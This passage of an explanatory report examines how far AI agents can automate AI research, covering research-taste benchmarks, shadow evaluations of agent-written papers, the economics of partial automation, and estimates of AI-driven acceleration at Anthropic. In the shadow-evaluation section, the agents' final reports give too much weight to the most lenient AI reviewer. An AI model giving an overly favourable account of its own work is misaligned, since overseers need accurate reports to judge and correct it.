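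In a second experiment, on four of the tasks, the models knew only that a hidden score existed and had to build their own tests of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either fall could be due to chance. But if the falls are real, models lose about half their advantage when they have to decide for themselves what counts as progress, as researchers usually do. The experts didn't attempt this version, so we don't know how much they would have lost.

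Predicting results is another part of taste, because a researcher who can foresee an outcome doesn't have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models had closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score would equal the previous one and the best prediction that random variation allows. At the present rate, models would close 90% of it around 2030. This progress is steady but much slower than a doubling every three months.

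### Whole projects, and when to give up

A model could do well on each of these tests and still run a project badly, because early decisions affect later ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on complete research questions. In its "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and that paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

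The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer fits the model's assumptions. The authors wrote out their questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, processors for experiments and access to the web.

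The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas, and each found something of minor interest in the results, but they rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the paper on changed data a 1.

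David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". The agent had apparently picked the personality traits by hand, used little training data without justifying the choice, and measured traits in a way that may have been circular. Viet Nguyen's main objection to the other paper was that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could. He also thought the paper mostly repeated earlier work. Both graders found the writing very hard to follow, even after the organisers asked the agents to make it clearer.

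These faults began with decisions in the first two days. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because it gave some basic positive results. The other agent gave up its initial hypotheses one after another and committed to a negative finding 40 hours ahead of its schedule. Each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, on a small, artificial or hand-picked dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. They repeated this until they reached their weakest ideas.

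A failed test is a good reason to drop an idea only if the test would probably have succeeded if the idea were right. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test detects a correct idea 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the idea is right from 50% to about 10%. If it detects a correct idea only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 42%, so an agent that gives up then is dropping an idea nearly as promising as it was before the test.

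Later, the agents made the opposite mistake and kept working on papers they should have abandoned. The AI reviewer that each agent could consult never recommended acceptance through 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly narrowed their claims instead of rethinking their data or methods. In their final reports, both gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. A fair comparison with a rival method overturned the personas paper's main claim, but the agent carried on with the paper. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have started again.

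Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that its authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. But they published the graders' reviews, and some collaborators held different views. Bias probably doesn't fully explain such low scores. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They haven't yet published results for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

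The collaborators still disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they couldn't abandon an early conclusion. TasteVal's transcripts partly support the second explanation. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check, and rarely cancelled one for any reason other than a bug. Part of this may be habit, because when Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments, it often predicted the results in advance and wrote down what would make it stop. Its multiplier rose by 38%, although that could be chance.

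Claude Opus 4.8 performed close to expert level when it had a score to improve, but far below it when it had to decide what would count as an answer. On TasteVal it had a multiplier of 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from the best human attempts. In the shadow evaluations, it wrote two papers that experts rejected outright.

### Whether taste can be trained

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. It compares taste with explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes, which models also used to do badly. Models' rapid improvement at designing studies supports this view. Jaffe and Sherburn add that companies may not have trained models for experimental taste yet, so the gains so far could be a by-product of general progress. A company that wanted to train for taste directly could build thousands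 of tasks like theirs, each scored within days.

The usual reply is that other kinds of research judgement give a model very little to learn from. The value of a question may not be clear for years, and even then it is hard to tell whether a project succeeded because of the question, the people or luck. Expert opinion arrives sooner but is unreliable. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Majority votes worked well for Galaxy Zoo, but they need many voters when each is barely better than chance. If each expert picks the better of two proposals 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 independent experts to be right 95% of the time.

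*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of a language model of that name, argues that good researchers rule out unpromising experiments before seeing any results. To do this, they have to recognise which past experience applies to a new problem, as well as remember how earlier experiments turned out. In 769 task records from 56 people on the project, agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, but people made most of the final decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may have kept those decisions whether or not the agents could have made them. The small share of planning in agents' work at OpenAI is ambiguous for the same reason, as is OpenAI's statement in November that people remain central to its research.

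Slow feedback can't completely prevent AI systems from learning research judgement, because people learn it from slow feedback too. A senior researcher may have seen only a few dozen projects finish, whereas a model can read about millions. But most of what it reads is about projects that worked well enough to publish, while a junior researcher also hears from her mentor about the ones that failed, and why. AI companies can fill this gap more easily than most laboratories, because their agents log every experiment, including the failures. The companies could train models on records of old projects, with the outcomes hidden, to predict which lines of work succeeded. These records still wouldn't show how untried ideas would have turned out.

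Models might also learn taste on problems with a clear score and then apply it to problems without one. The forum version of *TASTE* considers this uncertain, and argues that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check task carried over well to others. TasteVal offers a little evidence that some skill does carry over. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, Opus 5.0 still had about nine times the multiplier of Opus 4.5, roughly the same ratio as when the score was visible. However, somebody had still chosen the problem, and it still had a definite score.

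AI reviewers could supply a training signal, since they rejected the same two papers as the human graders in the shadow evaluations. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Mixing agents' papers with good human ones would show whether AI reviewers can tell them apart.

Training will probably give AI systems most of the skill needed to design studies and choose next steps, at least where results come back quickly. The evidence on choosing research questions is too poor to support a confident forecast. Repeated shadow evaluations would improve it, especially if the graders didn't know which papers came from agents. If newer models began to get papers accepted on several different questions, the case that taste is just another capability would be much stronger. If TasteVal multipliers kept doubling for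 two more years but agents' papers did not improve, the likelier explanation would be a lack of useful feedback.

The best test of whether models can choose good research questions would be more expensive. A funder could ask models and experienced researchers to rank the same 100 proposals, fund a random selection, and compare the rankings with the results several years later. The selection has to be random because a funder that supports only the top-ranked proposals never learns how the others would have turned out.

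## How much partial automation can speed research up

Until AI systems can choose research questions as well as experts do, agents will carry out only part of each project. The speedup will then depend on how long the human part takes and whether a laboratory can reorganise its work. In AI research, it will also depend on feedback, because faster research produces better agents, which can speed up research further.

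### One project under Amdahl's law

Suppose judgement takes 20% of a project's time, and agents do the other 80% ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast agents could make it only five times as fast, because the 20% would remain.

Somebody also has to check the agents' work. If checking takes 10% of the original time, the project as a whole takes 38% of the original time, so the speed-up falls to 2.6 and the limit to 3.3.

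| What people still do (share of original time) | Speed-up with agents ten times as fast | Limit with infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement (20%) | 3.6 | 5 |
| Judgement (20%) and checking (10%) | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Judgement (20%) and checking (5%) | 3.0 | 4 |
| Checking (10%), while agents do the judgement | 5 | 10 |
| Checking (5%), while agents do the judgement | 6.7 | 20 |

In the second row, making the agents another ten times faster raises the speed-up only from 2.6 to 3.2. Halving the time that judgement takes would raise it to 3.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit with its code reviews, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

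Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a researcher can start other projects while her agents work. In the second row, judgement and checking take 30% of the time she used to spend on each project. She could therefore complete 3.3 times as many projects a year even if the agents worked no faster than she did, as long as she could run enough projects at once. Each project would take 10% longer, but the delay matters only if the next project depends on its result.

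### Weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole industries. Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calls the tasks that hold back the others "weak links". He and Christopher Tonetti argue that if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the tasks left to people come to limit overall progress, even when machines do most of the work and improve quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones, who also studied the burden of knowledge, for a similar point about research, that each extra unit of the computing power that runs agents adds less as that power grows relative to human labour.

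In the first row of the table, judgement took 20% of the project's time before the agents arrived and takes 71% afterwards. Because the work that isn't automated takes up a growing share of the time, automating the last few tasks can bring a larger gain than automating all the earlier ones. If agents do half of the work instantly, the project runs twice as fast. If they do 90%, it runs ten times as fast, and if they do 99%, a hundred times as fast.

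This assumes that people can move to the tasks that remain. The researcher in the example did everything herself, so she could use the time she saved on execution for judgement. Suppose instead that ten people share the work, two who only make decisions and eight who only carry them out. If agents take over all the execution and the eight can learn to make good decisions, the group can complete five times as many projects. If they can't, the group still has only two people who can decide, so it saves eight salaries but completes no more projects than before.

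A laboratory can get around a bottleneck by reorganising a project to need less of the scarce input. Suppose the researcher used to spend three-quarters of her judgement time choosing which of four experiments to run, because each took weeks to code. If agents can now run all four at once, she only has to judge the results. Her judgement time falls from 20% to 5% of the original project time and execution still takes 8%, so the project runs 7.7 times as fast, above the old limit of five.

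However, she needs four times as many processors. If the agents have to run the experiments one after another, execution takes 32% of the original time and the project runs only 2.7 times as fast, so she would have done better to choose one experiment. Reorganising therefore works best where experiments need little computing power, and it can't help a company that has only enough for one large training run.

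### What eight times the code implies

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code as before, which suggests that its staff have reorganised some of their work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code.

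Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. He assumes that agents help only with coding and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. At an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, the increase in a researcher's output is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is 2.8. The estimate barely changes at other elasticities.

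| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speed-up of coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers would spend most of their day coding. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, so the result is partly luck. Kwa thinks the elasticity of substitution is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on code.

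The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a trial in early 2025, developers who used AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for comparable jobs, though this estimate is very imprecise. If Anthropic's code is equally wordy, and agents speed up important code less than trivial code, a researcher's output has only about doubled. Staff may also write code they barely need, such as a web page for watching a long-running agent, because writing it is easy and fun. But Kwa counts no benefit from AI outside coding. His central estimate is a factor of about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

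A company whose researchers are 2.8 times as productive does not progress 2.8 times as fast, because it also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up = (increase in labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require 3.5 times the labour. Growth in compute also adds to progress, even though AI doesn't cause it directly. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast.

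### Coding, compute and taste in the AI Futures model

Greenblatt's formula treats all labour alike, so it can't show what happens if agents write code well but choose experiments badly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, separates the two. In its model, coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments a company can carry out. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each one:

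research effort = research taste × experiments carried out

Kwa says the group's way of combining labour and compute is similar to the formula with an elasticity of 1. The table uses Greenblatt's weights to illustrate how each input would contribute, and its figures are not the group's forecasts.

| Change | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| Ten times the coding labour | 3.5 |
| Ten times the experimental compute | 2.8 |
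| Taste that makes each experiment twice as informative | 2 |
| All three | 20 |

Doubling taste speeds research up as much as multiplying coding labour by 3.5 or compute by 4.7. Better taste also helps just as much when compute is scarce, whereas extra coding labour may help less than the table indicates if it substitutes poorly for compute. The group therefore expects automated coding to produce the first part of the speed-up, and AI systems with better taste than people to produce much of the later part.

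The model's predictions depend heavily on how quickly AI taste improves. If it soon exceeds that of the best researchers, progress can speed up a lot on the same processors. If it stalls below that level, coding agents still help, but people's choices limit how much a company learns. The evidence on taste is mixed, so both are possible. Multiplying taste by the number of experiments is also a simplification, because good choices matter less to a laboratory that can try everything.

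### The feedback condition

AI research produces systems that can do more AI research. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback has to be for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. If efficiency rises by 1%, does the amount of improvement that researchers make per year rise by more than 1%? If so, the growth rate itself keeps rising. In symbols, the condition is

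ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here Ȧ is the improvement in efficiency per year, C is the capability of AI models, and ε(x,y) is the percentage change in x when y rises by 1%. The first term measures how past discoveries affect new ones. This term is well below 1 in industries such as farming and semiconductors, where ideas have become harder to find. The second term measures the new feedback, in which better algorithms make models more capable, and those models then find more improvements.

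To estimate the condition, the economists add research effort, R, which combines researchers, agents and experimental compute. They then rearrange it into three factors:

[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

| Factor | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | How much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort | 1 |
| Second | How much research effort rises when models become more capable | Unknown |
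| Third | How much more capable models become when efficiency rises | 6.5 |

The first factor is 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency can keep doubling at the same pace only if research effort also doubles each time. The third factor comes from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The feedback sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the feedback to sustain itself, adopting Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

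The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

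### How much the estimate can move

Small changes to the inputs can reverse that conclusion or make it much stronger.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula | 15% | 5% |
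| The same weight, and staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 2.4% |

The tenfold figure is one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and on its own it would put AI research past the threshold. But research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster than assumed but efficiency didn't, each unit of research effort achieved less, and the threshold is higher.

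The last two rows are probably closer to the truth about staff productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research needs more than the tasks people do. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains.

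Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The figures in the last row give a factor of about 6.5, so modest changes to the inputs are enough to explain why he is more sceptical than the economists.

All these rows use an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably risen. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier. If the company's models improved by less than 4.5 points between the polls, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold. But METR regards these polls as very weak evidence.

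The third factor is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that better algorithms help as much as more training compute. That assumption would be wrong if many of the algorithms help mainly in larger models. In a note for METR, two of the paper's economists call the calculation a first draft and "very loose", and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### A one-time gain and a lasting acceleration

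A large speed-up can happen without a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and agents double that pace to 28. The table compares the total gain if the pace stays at 28 points a year with the total gain if it keeps doubling every year.

| Years after the change | Pace never changes | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
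| 2 | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| 3 | 42 | 84 | 196 |

After one year, nobody could tell a one-time doubling from the start of a lasting acceleration by looking at the models' scores. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same point with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that passes checks and gets into the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

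Suppose a/σ is 1.6 and half of the potential gain survives, so R is 0.8. A 10% improvement in one generation then leads to an 8% improvement in the next and 6.4% in the one after. If better checking raises the surviving share to 70%, R becomes 1.12, and the same 10% improvement leads to 11.2% and then 12.5%. A company could therefore push R above 1 by getting better at using agents' output, even if the agents were no more capable.

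In this model, adding researchers or processors speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that R is above 1. The time needed to build each new generation of models also limits how quickly improvements can compound. If R is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much labour the company has.

An acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They give the example of a model whose training depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, making one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Other improvements have a natural ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50% of a processor's capacity can at most double its speed. When METR tested agents on the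 NanoGPT speedrun, the agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

They also point out that AI might speed up only work that is easy to check. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while models improved at mathematics and programming but much less at other jobs. However, better models also earn more money, which buys more processors and data. This loop is slower than the feedback through algorithms, but it could sustain an acceleration even if that feedback is too weak to do so.

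Economists and commentators disagree about which of these effects will be stronger. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. Luis Garicano, who developed the model of experts and workers, and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to proving major results in about three years. The comparison is reasonable for algorithms that a quick experiment can test, but weaker for methods that researchers can judge only by testing them in a very large model.

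### The measured pace at Anthropic

Until recently, Anthropic's figures suggested that AI had less than doubled the pace of the company's research. In April 2026 the company put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling, and its August risk report still put it below a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

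In November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR gave its higher estimate of roughly a doubling. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure is higher partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. An earlier Anthropic estimate, without those models, was 1.7.

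Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI. In the spring, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent acceleration rested on a single model, Claude Mythos, and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

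That speed-up of 1.7 is close to the 1.8 that follows from Kwa's estimate, although both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much. By Greenblatt's formula, it corresponds to researchers being about 2.7 times as productive. If they were 12 times as productive, as the staff polls suggest, the speed-up would be almost 4. Delay may explain some of the difference, since help that researchers received in October can improve only later models. But staff also answered the polls quickly and informally, so their answers may be unreliable.

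METR's figure could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

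These results make part of Naam's argument out of date. He wrote in September, when public data showed no sign of faster progress. His evidence that agents working alone reliably complete only short tasks has held up better. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

METR found a similar division of work, with most of the gain coming from AI that assists researchers. This fits Paleka's argument that agents can speed up research without running whole projects. METR (2026) had already argued in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

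The size of the speed-up now matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's confidence interval includes values below two, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends partly on how much certainty the policy requires.

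Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A one-time doubling would also meet the threshold, so meeting it does not show that the acceleration will compound. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

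To tell whether the acceleration sustains itself, researchers would need more detailed data on whether the pace keeps rising after allowing for growth in staff and computing power, and on how much each new model adds to research productivity. Randomised trials like those Ho and Whitfill propose would help, but Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper step: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much labour or compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has since published how well its models predict text after their initial training, and has invited other companies to do the same. Researchers could use a series of such results to track the pace of progress without relying on benchmarks, but companies would also have to publish the computing power used for each model so that researchers could separate the effect of better algorithms from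 that of larger training runs.
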